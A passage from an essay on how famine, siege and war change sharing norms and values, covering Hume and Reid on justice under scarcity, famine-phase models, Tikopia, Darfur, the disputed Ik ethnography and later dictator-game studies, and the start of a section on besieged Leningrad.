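# How famine, siege and war change moral norms, and what that means for idealizing human values

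## What does it mean to say that circumstances change a norm?

People living through famine, siege or war often do things they would condemn in ordinary times. They hide food, take what belongs to others or turn relatives away, and many return to their old rules once the emergency ends. Anthropologists, historians and economists have recorded such changes, and philosophers disagree about how to interpret them. One question is whether hardship changes what people care about or only what they have to do, given what they care about. The answer matters to philosophical theories that define a person's true values by what that person would want under improved conditions, because those theories have to say which conditions count as improved.

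Suppose a farming household gives grain to its neighbours in a normal year and hides its grain in a famine. The household's behaviour has changed, but that alone doesn't show that a norm has changed.

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and are ready to enforce. Whether the norm of sharing has changed therefore depends on how the rest of the village would react to the hidden grain. If the neighbours would be outraged, the norm still holds and the household is breaking it. If they would not object, because everyone now expects each family to keep its own grain, the norm has gone. The hiding is only weak evidence that the norm survives, since the family may be trying to avoid thieves rather than reproach.

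Enforcement is what people do to make others keep a norm, from gossip to fines, exclusion and force. Starving neighbours may be too weak to shame anybody, and a threat to withhold help next year has little effect when the people making it may not live that long. So enforcement can fail while everyone still expects to be given grain and resents not getting it. If this goes on for long, it becomes harder to distinguish failed enforcement from a change in the norm itself, because people who cannot punish a breach for two years may stop being ready to punish one.

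That leaves the household's values, the things its members care about for their own sake and use to judge actions and outcomes. They may care about their neighbours as much as before. In a normal year they can easily spare a basket of grain, but in a famine giving it away may mean that their child starves. The same concern for the neighbours, and the same greater concern for the child, would then lead them to share in a normal year and refuse in a famine. Or they may have stopped caring whether the neighbours live, and someone who saw only their actions could not tell which had happened.

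People can fail to meet a norm and still hold it. Nanama and Frongillo (2011), in *Altered social cohesion and adverse psychological experiences with chronic food insecurity*, describe interviews with 33 people from ten households in northern Burkina Faso, where food runs short in most years. Villagers give food to kin and to the needy, and Islamic teaching recommends giving up to a tenth of one's earnings, which most give in cereals. Seven of the ten household heads were seriously troubled that they could not do this properly. One man of 44, unable to spare whole baskets, took a little from his store so that the women could make cake for the needy. He was giving less but still judged his giving against the full tenth. This is good evidence that the standard survived, though it comes from chronic shortage rather than famine.

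Memories of the 1988 famine in Abyei, on the border of Sudan and South Sudan, are harsher. In the World Peace Foundation's *Guilt, shame, and maternal agency*, a writer with family in the area repeats an aunt's account of neighbours who starved while their closest relatives had cows. After the famine, some of those who had watched could not bear the shame, and some left the area. Yet during the same famine a local chief told his wives to give milk to anyone who asked. The shame shows that the norm was in force afterwards, but it is weaker evidence of what people expected of one another in the worst months.

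The effect of a famine on a household's sharing also depends on why the household shared in good years. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, distinguishes rules that people enforce with sanctions, conventions that people follow as long as most others do, and motives that a person has internalized. A family that shares because it fears gossip will stop when the gossip stops. One that shares because other families do will stop when they stop, even if nobody's feelings have changed. A family that has internalized sharing will probably continue the longest and feel guilty when it stops.

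### Hume on abundance and extreme want

The classic argument that circumstances can suspend a moral rule comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of Justice*, the third section of the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he sets out to show that justice, by which he chiefly means respect for property, owes its whole origin and merit to its usefulness to the public. He imagines changing one feature of human life at a time and asks whether justice would still be useful.

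Hume first imagines that nature gives everyone, without labour, more than they could want. Nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours, since anyone who lost an object could pick up another just as good, and justice would be an "idle ceremonial". He thinks some things are already this abundant in ordinary life. People leave air and water in common, and they do the same with fertile land where there is plenty of it and few people.

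Next he varies the people and keeps the supplies the same. If everyone felt as much concern for others as for themselves, promises and boundary stones would have no purpose. Close families come near to this. At the other extreme, a decent man who ends up among ruffians, far from any law, may arm himself with any sword he can seize, no matter who owns it.

Hume next imagines a society so short of necessities that no amount of thrift or work can keep most of its members alive. He expects readers to agree that "the strict laws of justice are suspended" there. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will save them without asking whose it was. In a starving city under siege, nobody who sees a way to survive will die out of respect for property. Hume reasons that justice exists to secure happiness and safety by keeping order in society. When the society is about to perish anyway, disorder can't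 make things worse, so the rule no longer serves its purpose and no longer binds. The rule can also give way in less severe shortages, when the authorities open granaries without the owners' consent. Hume even suggests that if a crowd with no government over it used force to divide the bread equally in a famine, nobody would call that a crime.

Hume's last case of this kind is public war, in which the parties suspend justice towards each other because it no longer benefits either. Here the laws of war, which are rules suited to the combatants' new situation, replace justice. He says a civilized nation must drop these laws too if its enemy keeps no rules at all.

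So the rules of justice bind in the middle range, where goods are limited but work can increase them, and where people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fair dealing. (John Rawls, the twentieth-century political philosopher, built a version of this condition into his own theory under the name of moderate scarcity.)

Applied to the hidden grain, the argument implies that famine suspends the neighbours' duty to leave the household's store alone. Hume's own examples are opened granaries and bread divided by force, and they do not defend hoarding. But the household can also plead self-preservation, so the argument frees both sides to act without settling who should eat.

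Hume thinks a moral standard remains even when starvation suspends the rules of property. He writes that a starving person may look after himself in any way that "prudence can dictate, or humanity permit", so humanity still limits what he may do. A later passage confirms this. Hume says there that if human beings lived among rational creatures too weak ever to resist them, they would owe those creatures no justice, but "the laws of humanity" would still require them to treat the creatures gently.

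A distinction in Hume's *Some farther Considerations with regard to Justice*, an appendix to the same book, helps explain why humanity should outlast property. Hume compares the good that benevolence does to a wall, which rises with every stone anyone adds, and the good that justice does to a vault, in which each stone would fall without the others. Respecting one more granary achieves nothing once everybody else is looting, whereas a bowl of porridge given to one child does its full good whatever anybody else does. Sharing grain is partly mutual insurance, in which a family gives this year in order to receive the next. That part is like the vault, and a famine that strikes every household at once will bring it down. But sharing grain also feeds the hungry, and that good, like the wall, doesn't depend on everyone taking part.

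On this account, the norm varies with circumstances, but the standards by which Hume judges norms, public benefit and humanity, stay the same. His passage on war fits this account less well. When an enemy follows no rules, he recommends making every encounter as bloody as possible for the aggressor, and he does not repeat the proviso about humanity. It is unclear how much restraint he would keep in the worst cases.

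### Does a duty end when it stops being useful?

An obvious objection is that an obligation need not lapse when it stops being useful. A borrower who owes money to a miser still owes it, even if repayment will do no one any good. Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, develops this objection in *Is justice natural or artificial?*, a chapter of a 1788 book. He argues that anyone who can feel gratitude and resentment already has a notion of what people are due, because a favour is more than one's due and an injury is less. He concludes that people perceive the obligation of justice as "distinct from its utility", a phrase that Powell and Yaffe, in *Reid on Favors, Injuries, and the Natural Virtue of Justice*, place at the centre of his case against Hume.

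The two men agree on what people may do about bread in a famine but disagree on how to describe it. Reid argues that dividing the bread equally by force does not suspend justice, because justice requires the division. He holds that the right to life includes a right to the means of life, which outranks a rich man's right to his stores. The survivor owes compensation when he can afford it, like a debtor who has gone bankrupt through no fault of his own. Reid also points out that an argument about property does not affect the rest of justice, including the rights not to be killed or locked up.

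This distinction affects what people owe each other after a siege. If the owner's right to his flour lapsed during the siege, whoever took it owes him nothing. If the right still held but was overridden, the taker owes him compensation, and we can look at whether survivors repay what they took, or think they should.

Estlund offers a more general reason to doubt that a standard disappears when the mechanisms that support it do. He distinguishes three sets of conditions: those in which people need rules of justice, those in which such rules emerge, and those in which the standard of justice applies. If a law requiring everyone to drive on the left expires, left may still be the correct side. He allows that the standard may fade if every mechanism behind it has been gone for too long. Estlund is writing about a society of morally flawless people, so applying his point to starving people extends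 it, but the extension seems fair. The collapse of policing in a siege does not by itself show that theft has become acceptable.

Hume saw part of this difficulty in *Of the measures of allegiance*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* on the duty to obey a government that has turned to tyranny. People no longer have an interest in obeying, so the obligation based on that interest ends. But their sense of moral duty lasts longer, because people are "mightily addicted to general rules" and apply them beyond the original reasons for adopting them. He repeats the observation in *Of Political Society*, another section of the *Enquiry*, with the example that rules of chastity based on the care of infants also bind women too old to have children. He thinks people do make exceptions, but mostly ones that are themselves general rules, drawn from many common instances. Tyranny is common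 enough to have produced such an exception. Famine and siege presumably are too, though Hume does not draw that inference.

In *Justice and the Tendency towards Good*, Chamberlain reads Hume as saying that people approve of a type of act because acts of that type tend to do good, and that habit then extends their approval to a particular act they know will do no good. This would explain why the borrower feels bound to repay the miser even though he knows this repayment won't help anyone.

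The reply explains why people still feel bound, but it does not show whether they are bound, and Reid would never have accepted an explanation of the feeling as proof of the duty. The reply also makes guilt hard to interpret as evidence. A woman who is ashamed of hiding grain may be recognizing a duty that still holds, or she may be feeling the pull of a habit whose reason temporarily no longer applies.

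In *Of Passive Obedience*, Hume rejects the maxim that justice should be done though the universe be destroyed. No governor, he argues, hesitates to burn the suburbs when they help the enemy to approach. But he still wants the habit of following the rules of justice to be strong, and he has no patience with a preacher who makes a study of the exceptions, since people are already too ready "to embrace and to extend" them.

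### Idealization and the two questions

A man with a headache wants to take a pill from a bottle, not knowing that somebody has put the wrong tablets in it. Most people would say that what he would want if he knew is a better guide to what he really cares about. Idealization applies the same thought to all of a person's values, defining them by what the person would want under improved conditions, such as full information. But even if the members of the household knew everything about their stores, their neighbours' stores and the next harvest, they may still want to hide the grain if asked during the famine, and be horrified at the idea if asked in a good year. Neither answer rests on a mistake of fact. If only the norm has changed, this is not a serious problem, because one set of values can recommend different conduct in different years. If the values themselves change with the food supply,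 more information will not settle which set is the true one, and whoever does the idealizing has to choose the circumstances in which to ask. Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, defends a related limit, arguing that there are features of the world that no theory of justice can plausibly "idealize away".

How serious the difficulty is depends on two facts about what happens to real people. The first is whether only their behaviour changes, or also the norm, its enforcement, or what they value. The second is whether the change reverses when the food returns or the fighting stops. A quick reversal could mean that values never changed, or that they follow circumstances closely and changed twice. A slow or failed reversal is no easier to interpret, since a village may go on hoarding because its people care less about one another, or because those who used to shame the hoarders are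 dead.

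## What happens to sharing as a famine deepens?

Several anthropologists have looked for a usual order in how people treat one another as food runs out. In one version, people first share more than usual, then share only with close kin, and finally may stop sharing even within the household.

Thomas, Paine and Brenton put this version together from two earlier reviews. In a 1978 volume on extinction and survival in human populations, Laughlin, Brady and colleagues sorted responses to hunger into economic, social, political and ideological ones. Robert Dirks, who wrote a chapter of that volume, sorted the responses by the severity of the shortage in his own 1980 survey.

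Dirks took his stages from the physiologist Hans Selye, who held that an animal's body goes through the same three stages under any prolonged strain. In the alarm stage it mobilizes its reserves, in the resistance stage it holds out by using them up, and in the exhaustion stage it has none left. Dirks applied these stages to whole communities. Thomas and colleagues kept them but called the first two exploration and retrenchment, because they thought these names fitted social life better.

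The exploration phase begins when a shortage is worse than people expect in an ordinary bad season. They work harder, try other sources of food and revive ties with distant relatives and allies, and they share more than usual. They look to their leaders for a solution and challenge those who fail to provide one. Most riots and rebellions happen in this phase, while people still have the strength for them. Traditions, if anything, grow stronger, and myths about survival remind people how they ought to behave. None of these changes concerns children or the old in particular.

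During retrenchment, people save their energy, hide their food stores and tell visitors they have run out. They share only with close relatives or members of the household, and press others to repay old debts. The poor, the chronically ill and the elderly drop out of the sharing network. Theft and violence increase. Leaders have less to give away, so they rely more on police, soldiers, foreign aid or their control of ritual, and those who claim a special connection with the supernatural gain power.

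At the point of exhaustion, even families stop cooperating. People hoard food from members of their own household, and some form pairs or join gangs of young people who forage and rob. Families may expel, sell or abandon children and old people. Leaders no longer matter much because they have nothing to distribute, and people give up many rituals because they seem useless against an unpredictable world. But Thomas and colleagues add that some sharing often continues even in the most extreme conditions.

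The first two phases don't require any change in what people care about. The household that hid its grain could have the same concerns throughout, giving more than usual when its neighbours first go short and stopping once its own stores run low.

Other studies that Thomas and colleagues cite only partly fit the model. Migrant families in a Mexico City shanty town cooperated through moderate shortages and looked after themselves in severe ones. In India, though, households cut their commitments to outsiders fairly early in a famine and later turned to village charity and wealthy patrons, so some people were still giving at that stage.

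### Who loses their share first

The comparison with a body leaves out the differences between households, which Thomas and colleagues themselves stress. A body has one set of reserves and lives or dies as a whole, but households in a village have very different reserves, so one family can be close to exhaustion while another profits. In northern Nigeria, according to the geographer Michael Watts, poor Hausa farmers sold their animals, pledged their farms and borrowed grain at ruinous rates during shortages. Their rich neighbours bought the animals cheaply, lent the grain and ended up with the land.

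If the poor and the chronically ill lose their claims first as sharing contracts, the village may have weighed need against kinship and chosen kinship, or it may have dropped the people who could neither repay a gift nor punish a refusal. Thomas and colleagues report that famine hits hardest the people others regard as economically replaceable. In Hausa households, adult men got more of the food so that they could do the heavy work of cultivation. That rule may benefit everyone who depends on the harvest, but it also favors the men.

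Sharing may also have declined long before the famine. Nineteenth-century Hausa villages had gift exchange, communal work groups, redistribution by the rich, and central granaries stocked from a grain tithe. Watts found that many of these arrangements had weakened or disappeared by the 1970s. Thomas and colleagues connect such losses with cash crops and wage labour, which make households compete with one another and send surplus food out of the region. An observer who arrived during a famine in the 1970s and saw little sharing could easily attribute the whole decline to hunger.

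Some effects of a famine last after it ends. Hausa households began with steps they could undo, such as eating famine foods and borrowing from kin, and sold land only near the end. A family that has sold its land may be as willing to share as before but no longer have anything to give.

### Tikopia in the early 1950s

Tikopia is a small Polynesian island in the Solomons whose people were known for their hospitality. The anthropologist Raymond Firth lived there in 1928–29. When he returned with a colleague, James Spillius, they witnessed a famine, which Firth describes in a chapter of *Social Change in Tikopia* (1959). Much of what follows comes from Sahlins's account of their findings in *Stone Age Economics*. He dates the hurricanes that caused the famine to January 1952 and March 1953, and the worst hunger to the last months of 1953, though elsewhere in the book he puts the hurricanes a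 year later.

Food sharing followed the first two phases closely. Where the shortage was mild, related families pooled their food and cooked it in one oven. As it got worse, they shared less and stole more. Firth estimated that theft was five times as common as on his first visit. Thieves had once taken mainly small luxuries, but now they took staple foods and even crops meant for ritual. Members of chiefly houses stole too. The two visits were about 25 years apart, and other changes during that time may explain part of the increase.

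Hosts who would once have given visitors a meal now apologized for having none to offer. Families locked their food in boxes and left someone at home to guard it. A kinsman who suspected there was food in the house would sit and chat, hoping his host would give in. The host nearly always waited until his kinsman had gone before opening the box.

This is better evidence about the norm than hidden grain usually is, because fear of thieves doesn't explain it. A host had little reason to fear that the relative chatting beside him would seize the food. He kept the box shut because opening it would have forced him to share or to refuse openly, and the relative stayed because he knew that. Both men still recognized the duty to feed a visiting kinsman, although the visitor could no longer do much to enforce it. Firth's summary was that manners continued while morals degenerated.

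Sahlins goes further and argues that the famine exposed an existing conflict between the household and wider kin. He finds the same conflict where nobody was starving. Maori proverbs advised people to eat their food underdone, because once it was cooked they would have to share it. Bemba housewives in what is now Zambia hid the beer when an elderly relative visited. Sahlins was defending a theory of the household, and Tikopia suited it well. But these examples show that people can honour a rule of hospitality and still evade it in good years, though on Tikopia such evasion became routine during the famine.

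The island departed from the model in several ways. Even after the first hurricane, when exploration should have been bringing people together, households other than the chiefs' planned their recovery almost entirely around their own families. Some brothers who had held land in common quarrelled over it, and a few divided it permanently with exact boundaries. Households became more tightly knit instead of breaking up, and Firth thought the famine had revealed "the solidarity of the elementary family". But the famine probably never became severe enough to test the model's last phase. Most of the islanders survived, and the colonial government sent relief after the 1952 cyclone, as the Solomon Encyclopaedia's *Tikopia and Santa Ana Resettlement Scheme* records.

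The chiefs' position is harder to classify. People stopped paying them customary dues and robbed their gardens almost openly. Old stories circulated about chiefs who had driven the commoners off the island when food ran short, and after some leading men held a private meeting, the people of one district mobilized to resist expulsion. The rule against taking a chief's food had failed in practice, but everyone still accepted that the chiefs should survive, whoever else had to die. It was easy to accept this, though, as long as nobody actually had to die for the chiefs.

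Ritual also declined, but perhaps for a different reason from the one in the model. In his *Additional Notes from 1952-53 ("Children's Ceremonies" Article)* (1953), Spillius recorded that ceremonies for children had become less frequent and attributed this partly to a lack of resources during the famine. Families who could not provide a feast may still have believed in the ceremony.

### Darfur in 1984–85

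According to Thomas and colleagues, continued hunger narrows behaviour until people do only what meets their immediate bodily needs. The strongest evidence against this comes from Darfur, in western Sudan, where Alex de Waal did most of his 18 months of fieldwork between 1985 and 1987. He estimates that the famine there killed about 100,000 people, mostly children aged one to four.

De Waal's *Is Famine Relief Irrelevant to Rural People?* describes how, in May and June 1985, people all over Darfur left relief camps, and towns where they could earn money, and walked home to plant. They were eating once a day or every other day, mostly wild leaves and berries, and the harvest was four or five months away. Some of the most desperate people had gathered around the town of Malha, and they left even though farm wages there had tripled. Many of those leaving the camps took a sack of grain saved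 from their rations. Others sold relief grain to buy seed, tools or transport home.

De Waal concludes that people in the famine mainly aimed to keep their animals alive and to cultivate, even though another course might have given them a lower risk of dying. He therefore calls their actions strategies against destitution instead of using the usual term "survival strategies". According to the publisher's summary of his book *Famine That Kills*, people's priority was to preserve their way of life for the future rather than to save every possible life.

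The farmers believed that they had no control over who would die and some control over who would end up destitute. Someone who believes that will put his effort into the farm however much he loves his children, so de Waal's evidence doesn't show that they valued their farms above their children's lives. The belief was at least partly right. Over the two years from June 1984, households below subsistence level had a death rate of 27.5 per thousand per year, against 30.1 for those at or above it, which is no real difference. De Waal blames dirty water, crowding and diseases such as measles for the extra deaths, and he found no evidence that eating relief grain had saved anyone.

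These figures also count against Thomas and colleagues' claim that the poorest die first. Atkins (2020), in *Famine*, explains that this often isn't true in sub-Saharan Africa, because infections spread through crowded feeding centres and kill the poor and the better-off together. (His table gives 250,000 deaths for Darfur and neighbouring Kordofan combined, so even the size of the disaster is uncertain.) Unequal power still affected who could claim food. The government at first planned to give a third of the relief to its own employees and to townspeople, and people in el Fasher and Mellit rioted when subsidized grain ran out. The townspeople had a norm that the government must feed them and were ready to enforce it. The villagers had no such norm to lose, since they treated relief as a surprise and did not expect it to continue.

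De Waal was writing about relief and does not trace who shared with whom, so his account of Darfur does not test whether sharing shrinks as a famine deepens. He also warns against generalizing from Darfur. Northern Ethiopia, for example, had far fewer wild foods in the same years.

### Nyasaland in 1949 and the evidence for the last phase

The model compares each phase with what people did before the famine, which assumes that they had settled customs. Megan Vaughan's *The Story of an African Famine* (2007), a history of the 1949 famine in Nyasaland (now Malawi), gives reason to doubt this. It places the famine within two centuries of change in the south of the country, including changes in kinship, the position of women and the gap between rich and poor. If people's duties to their kin were already shifting, then when someone did not give food to a relative in 1949, the reason could have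 been hunger or an older dispute about who owed food to whom.

Vaughan reconstructed the famine decades later, from sources that ranged from Colonial Office papers to the songs of women who had lived through it. Officials wrote down what the administration wanted to know, which seldom included what happened between a wife and her husband's relatives. The songs come only from survivors, and singers can change a song over the years.

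The evidence is weakest for exhaustion, the phase most relevant to the claim that hunger destroys moral feeling. Thomas and colleagues rely on Colin Turnbull's disputed book about the Ik of Uganda and a psychiatric study of stress on small islands for their evidence of hoarding within the household. Laughlin and Brady's volume also has a chapter by Turnbull on the Ik, along with chapters on West Indian slave societies, the Mexico City migrants and famine in the myths of two peoples. These cases are too different from one another, and too few of them are famines that someone observed from beginning to end, to establish a fixed sequence.

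Extreme cases probably also get more than their share of attention. Atkins recalls that some 470 million people saw a single 1984 television report from Korem in Ethiopia, where thousands were starving. A village that went hungry but kept sharing would have drawn no television crews and few anthropologists. Dirks warned that the start of a famine can look much like an ordinary hungry season, so observers may also miss the phase in which people are most generous.

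Atkins gives a rough order of his own for what households do, from eating less to begging and migration, but cautions that it varies too much between places to predict the course of a famine. Early in his order, households send children to neighbours or relatives who still have food. In the model, children leave the household in the last phase, when their families expel, sell or abandon them. An outsider who counts the people in each house can't tell whether a missing child was sent to someone who could feed her or was given up.

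## Did famine make the Ik selfish?

The best-known account of parents giving up their children in a famine is *The Mountain People* (1972), by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. It is about the Ik, a small people of north-eastern Uganda who live by farming, foraging and beekeeping. Turnbull did his fieldwork between 1964 and 1967, and drought brought famine in 1965 and 1966. By then, the Ik could no longer hunt on good land that had become a national park. A neighbouring people still speak of a "year of one cup", which Sapiens' *Is a More Generous Society Possible?* traces to a government ration of one cup of maize per person.

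According to Turnbull, Ik mothers put their children out to fend for themselves at about the age of three. Bower, in *The Forager King*, mentions other scenes from Turnbull's book, such as gangs of youths stealing scraps of food from the old and people tearing possessions off relatives who had just died. *Morality and the Ik* (1978), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, adds that people frowned on anyone who helped the needy. This detail matters more for the norm, because if neighbours disapproved of help, something like the opposite of a sharing norm had taken its place.

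Turnbull believed that the Ik had once had a moral code and had lost it. He thought they had adapted to chronic scarcity by developing a culture of extreme individualism, which people passed on to one another. As part of his case, he argued that the Ik defined *marang*, their word for "good", in terms of food. Goodness meant having food of one's own, and a good man was one with a full stomach. This summary of his argument comes from Bitef (1976), a Belgrade theatre festival's programme text about the director Peter Brook's stage version of Turnbull's book. Bitef (1976) adds that English speakers also talk of a good time and a good thrashing, so the word may be a poor guide to anyone's ethics.

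Turnbull recommended rounding up the Ik in something close to a military operation and moving them, in groups of about ten chosen regardless of age, sex or kinship, to parts of Uganda too remote for them to return. Townsend, Cronk and Aktipis quote this plan in *Setting the record straight on The Mountain People* (2020), an open letter asking the publisher to add a new foreword with an Ik co-author. Splitting up families makes sense only as a way to stop selfish habits from spreading, whereas the remedy would have been food if hunger was causing the behaviour.

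Many scholars accepted Turnbull's book. Margaret Mead called the Ik "monstrous beyond belief" on its dust jacket, and Richard Dawkins used their selfishness in *The Selfish Gene* to show how much human cultures differ. But *Misuse of Arcadia*, a review in Time, described Turnbull as shouting from a moral pit he had apparently dug himself.

### Barth and Heine on Turnbull's evidence

The Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth attacked the book in *On responsibility and humanity* (1974), calling it "a warning to us all". Bower reports that Barth complained Turnbull had no evidence, from oral history or any source except his own opinion, for the traditions the Ik had supposedly lost. Barth also thought it unethical to publish the names and photographs of people who had stolen cattle or otherwise broken the law. The journal printed a reply by Turnbull, and the next year he took part in a further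 exchange there, *More Thoughts on the Ik and Anthropology* (1975), with McCall, Wilson and colleagues.

The complaint about lost traditions is the more damaging one here. To show that famine destroyed a moral code, Turnbull needed to know what the code had been, but he had arrived only about a year before the famine. His critics have a similar problem, because nobody can say with much confidence that the Ik have returned to their old norms if nobody recorded them.

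The linguist Bernd Heine did fieldwork among the Ik in February and March 1983. In *The Mountain People* (1985), an article named after Turnbull's book, he reports that Pirre, where Turnbull did most of his research, at times had more non-Ik residents than Ik. Some of the people who told Turnbull about Ik social life were from another group, the Diding'a. Turnbull took the Ik for traditional hunters and gatherers, though he had called them "mountain farmers" in the title of a 1966 chapter. Heine found signs that farming had always been one of their main activities. The people he met were so unlike those in the book that he sometimes felt he was dealing with "an entirely different people". He concluded that Turnbull had projected his own feelings onto the Ik. Turnbull had already conceded something like this in the 1970s when, after seeing Brook's play, he told Brook that it had helped him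 see the Ik's humanity and how nasty he himself had become among them.

Heine stayed only two months, mainly to study the language, and he wasn't there in 1966. The Ik he met could have differed from Turnbull's simply because they had more to eat. But the Ik had gone through another famine and a cholera epidemic in 1981. If severe hunger made people selfish long after it ended, Heine should have seen some trace of that two years later, unless the second famine was much milder than the first.

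### The dictator games of 2016–18

*Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) differs from Heine's account. It allows that Turnbull may have described the selfishness accurately but argues that he misunderstood its cause.

Cathryn Townsend spent 2016 among the Ik and returned in 2017 and 2018. She saw households share food, water, beer, clothing and money all year round. Villagers fed an old man who lived alone, and one community permanently took in a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raid the Ik. In *Does Scarcity Lead to Selfishness?*, a 2021 article for Anthropology News, Townsend and two colleagues add that a hungry person who finds a neighbour eating may take some of the meal without asking. A common saying, *tomora maráŋ*, means that it is good to share, and it uses the same word for "good" that Turnbull had defined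 in terms of a full stomach.

To compare the Ik with other peoples, Townsend used the dictator game, an experiment in which one person divides a sum with an anonymous other who has no say. She recruited 120 adults in 18 villages and gave each of them twenty coins, worth about a day's wage. Thirty people played each of four versions:

- In the plain version, the recipient was simply another member of the community.
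- In another version, Townsend described the recipient as someone in need, for example a person who was old and hungry.
- Other players first had to say what they knew of the *kíʝáwika*, earth spirits that many Ik believe in, and whether these spirits trouble people who don't share and reward people who do.
- The last group heard both the questions about the spirits and the description of a needy recipient.

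In the plain version, the Ik gave away 23.3% on average, compared with a mean of 35.4% in 17 comparable studies of other societies. Townsend and colleagues used those studies to calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the next such study's result would be expected to fall. The interval was 18.9% to 51.9%, which includes the Ik average.

This test is fairly easy to pass, because a society would fall below the range only if it gave less than a fifth of the money. The Ik gave about a third less than the average, and across all four versions combined, their most common choice was to give nothing. But the Ik have little cash and need it for things like medical treatment. Townsend and colleagues suggest that the Ik associate money with trade and food with sharing. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, who share constantly in ordinary life, are also relatively selfish in these games. So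 the plain game is decent evidence that the Ik aren't extraordinarily selfish with money, but weaker evidence about what they would do with food.

The researchers also compared the Ik's giving with results from a large review of dictator games, mostly played in Western countries. The Ik gave about 30% across all four versions of the game, while the average of the review's 445 estimates was 27.7%. Both figures include versions designed to change how much people give.

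Players gave significantly more only when the experiment both mentioned a needy recipient and asked about the spirits. (Sapiens reports that mentioning the spirits made the Ik more generous, but this was true only when a needy recipient was mentioned too.) With thirty people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of need or of the spirits alone. It also can't show whether players in the combined version gave more because they felt for a hungry old person or because they feared punishment. Of the 60 people who answered the questions about the spirits, 46 said that the spirits trouble those who don't share, and 28 that they reward those who do. Belief in such spirits is a way of enforcing sharing that, unlike gossip, doesn't require neighbours with the strength to carry it out.

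The Ik also told Townsend that their custom is to share more in the dry season, which they call the hunger season. The fields produce nothing then, and people live on stored and foraged food. One middle-aged man explained that a person who keeps his whole granary for himself will run out anyway, and then nobody will share with him.

His reasoning is prudent, but it depends on someone else having food when he has none. Townsend and her colleagues stress in Anthropology News that such mutual insurance can collapse when everyone is in need at once. The Ik seem to know this. They accept that in a famine as severe as the one Turnbull saw, many people will die and there is little anyone can do.

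### Exhaustion and the argument from recovery

Townsend and colleagues conclude that the Ik's selfishness in the 1960s was a by-product of famine. Drawing on Dirks's survey of famines, which describes a final phase of exhaustion, they argue that starving people lost the physical capacity to cooperate. They compare the Ik with the Irish, some of whom ate human flesh during the famine of the 1840s, although nobody calls Irish culture cannibalistic. As further evidence, they argue that even if the norms of generosity collapsed in the 1960s, they had completely re-emerged within fifty years. The Maasai of East Africa seem to have had a similar experience. Drought and epidemics around the end of the nineteenth century caused starvation and a breakdown of social relations, but their system of giving livestock to partners in need returned when conditions improved.

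The argument from recovery works well against Turnbull. He thought selfishness was an adaptation to chronic scarcity, which the Ik still face in the poorest region of Uganda. On his theory they should have stayed selfish, but they changed, and without a military operation.

Exhaustion is less convincing as a complete explanation. It explains a mother who can't carry her child or a man too weak to fetch water for his father, but it explains less well why gangs of youths robbed the old, which takes energy, or why people disapproved of those who helped. Turnbull also claimed that healthy people with plenty of food still did not share. If he was right, something besides bodily weakness was involved, but Heine's criticisms make this sort of observation hard to rely on.

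Townsend and colleagues offer another idea that would explain it better. They compare sharing with the needy to a stag hunt, a game theory situation in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part. Each hunter does best by joining if the others join, but one who expects the others not to join does better by hunting a hare alone. A family with food in 1967 could have kept it because they no longer expected anyone to help them in return. They could have refused to share even if they were healthy and cared about their neighbours as much as ever.

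We can learn much less from the recovery about what people valued in 1966. The players' average age was 34, so most were born well after the famine. Their parents may have cared about sharing all along and taught it to them once there was food. Or the survivors may have stopped caring and learned to care again. Some of today's norms may also be new, since many Ik now combine Christian beliefs with older ones. Turnbull's biographer, Roy Richard Grinker, holds that famine never made the Ik give up their cultural tradition, in which case they had less to recover from.

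The way Townsend ran the games also leaves some uncertainty about how generous the Ik are now. She invited whichever adults were in the village when she visited, and she knew who had given what, although the recipients never did. Townsend, Cronk and Aktipis write that many Ik know and resent how Turnbull described them, so some players may have wanted to make a better impression on the next anthropologist. None of the games took place during a famine. Sapiens reports that Townsend had the impression that people who had been through trauma gave more than others. She plans to investigate this further, but even if she is right, people who are generous years after a disaster could have behaved in almost any way during it.

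Even if Turnbull's theory of Ik culture is wrong, individuals' values may have changed while they were starving. During the Second World War, researchers at the University of Minnesota put 36 conscientious objectors on a semi-starvation diet for six months. The men lost over a quarter of their body weight. According to Anthropology News, they became apathetic, withdrawn and obsessed with food, and some of the effects went beyond weakness, including an irrational hatred of other people. Their feelings about others changed without any change in their culture. If starvation did the same to the Ik, they may have cared less about their neighbours while it lasted. In *Anthropology as it should be*, Fox argues that the Ik show that terrible circumstances can make people behave really badly, but don't prove that people are bad at heart. That seems right about conduct, but it leaves open what the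 Ik felt when they behaved that way.

The anthropologist Lotte Meinert has discussed harsh passages of Turnbull's book with Ik elders. Her *Vulnerability and Wisdom in Inter-generational Situations of Hunger among Ik in Uganda* describes how the generations depend on each other. The young need the elders to initiate them and can lose the elders' blessing. The elders need food and care from the young, who may neglect them or leave them behind when a village moves or comes under attack. A blessing is worth little to someone who expects to starve, so a severe famine could leave old people without protection even if the young felt no differently about them. Some people who lived through the famine could still speak about this, but anyone alive today who was an adult in 1966 was young then, and would be describing how their own generation treated its elders.

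## How did people in besieged Leningrad judge right and wrong?

Hundreds of starving people in Leningrad, now St Petersburg, kept diaries, and many wrote down who had behaved badly, sometimes including themselves. By contrast, almost everything we know about how the Ik judged one another in 1966 comes from Turnbull.

German and Finnish armies besieged Leningrad for 872 days, from 8 September 1941 to 27 January 1944, trapping about two and a half million people. Bombers burned large food stores on the first day, and the authorities soon cut the bread ration five times. The ration was lowest in November and December 1941, when workers in military enterprises got 250 grams a day and everyone else got 125, according to *War, Fields, and Competing Economies of Death* (Hass, 2015). Half of that bread was sawdust, cellulose and other fillers, and the authorities issued almost no other food. At least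 800,000 civilians died during the siege, most of them from hunger. More than half a million people died in the first winter, which Leningraders called the Time of Death. By the spring of 1942, supplies were coming across Lake Ladoga, there were fewer people to feed, and the ration was again enough to keep a person alive.

Some people were much hungrier than others. Rations depended on the category of a person's card, and Leningraders called the Category III card a *smertnik*, or death certificate. Teenagers were especially vulnerable because they were classed as dependants, who got the lowest ration. The historian Antony Beevor, writing in The New York Review of Books, reports that about 15% of Communist Party members died, compared with nearly 40% of the population as a whole.

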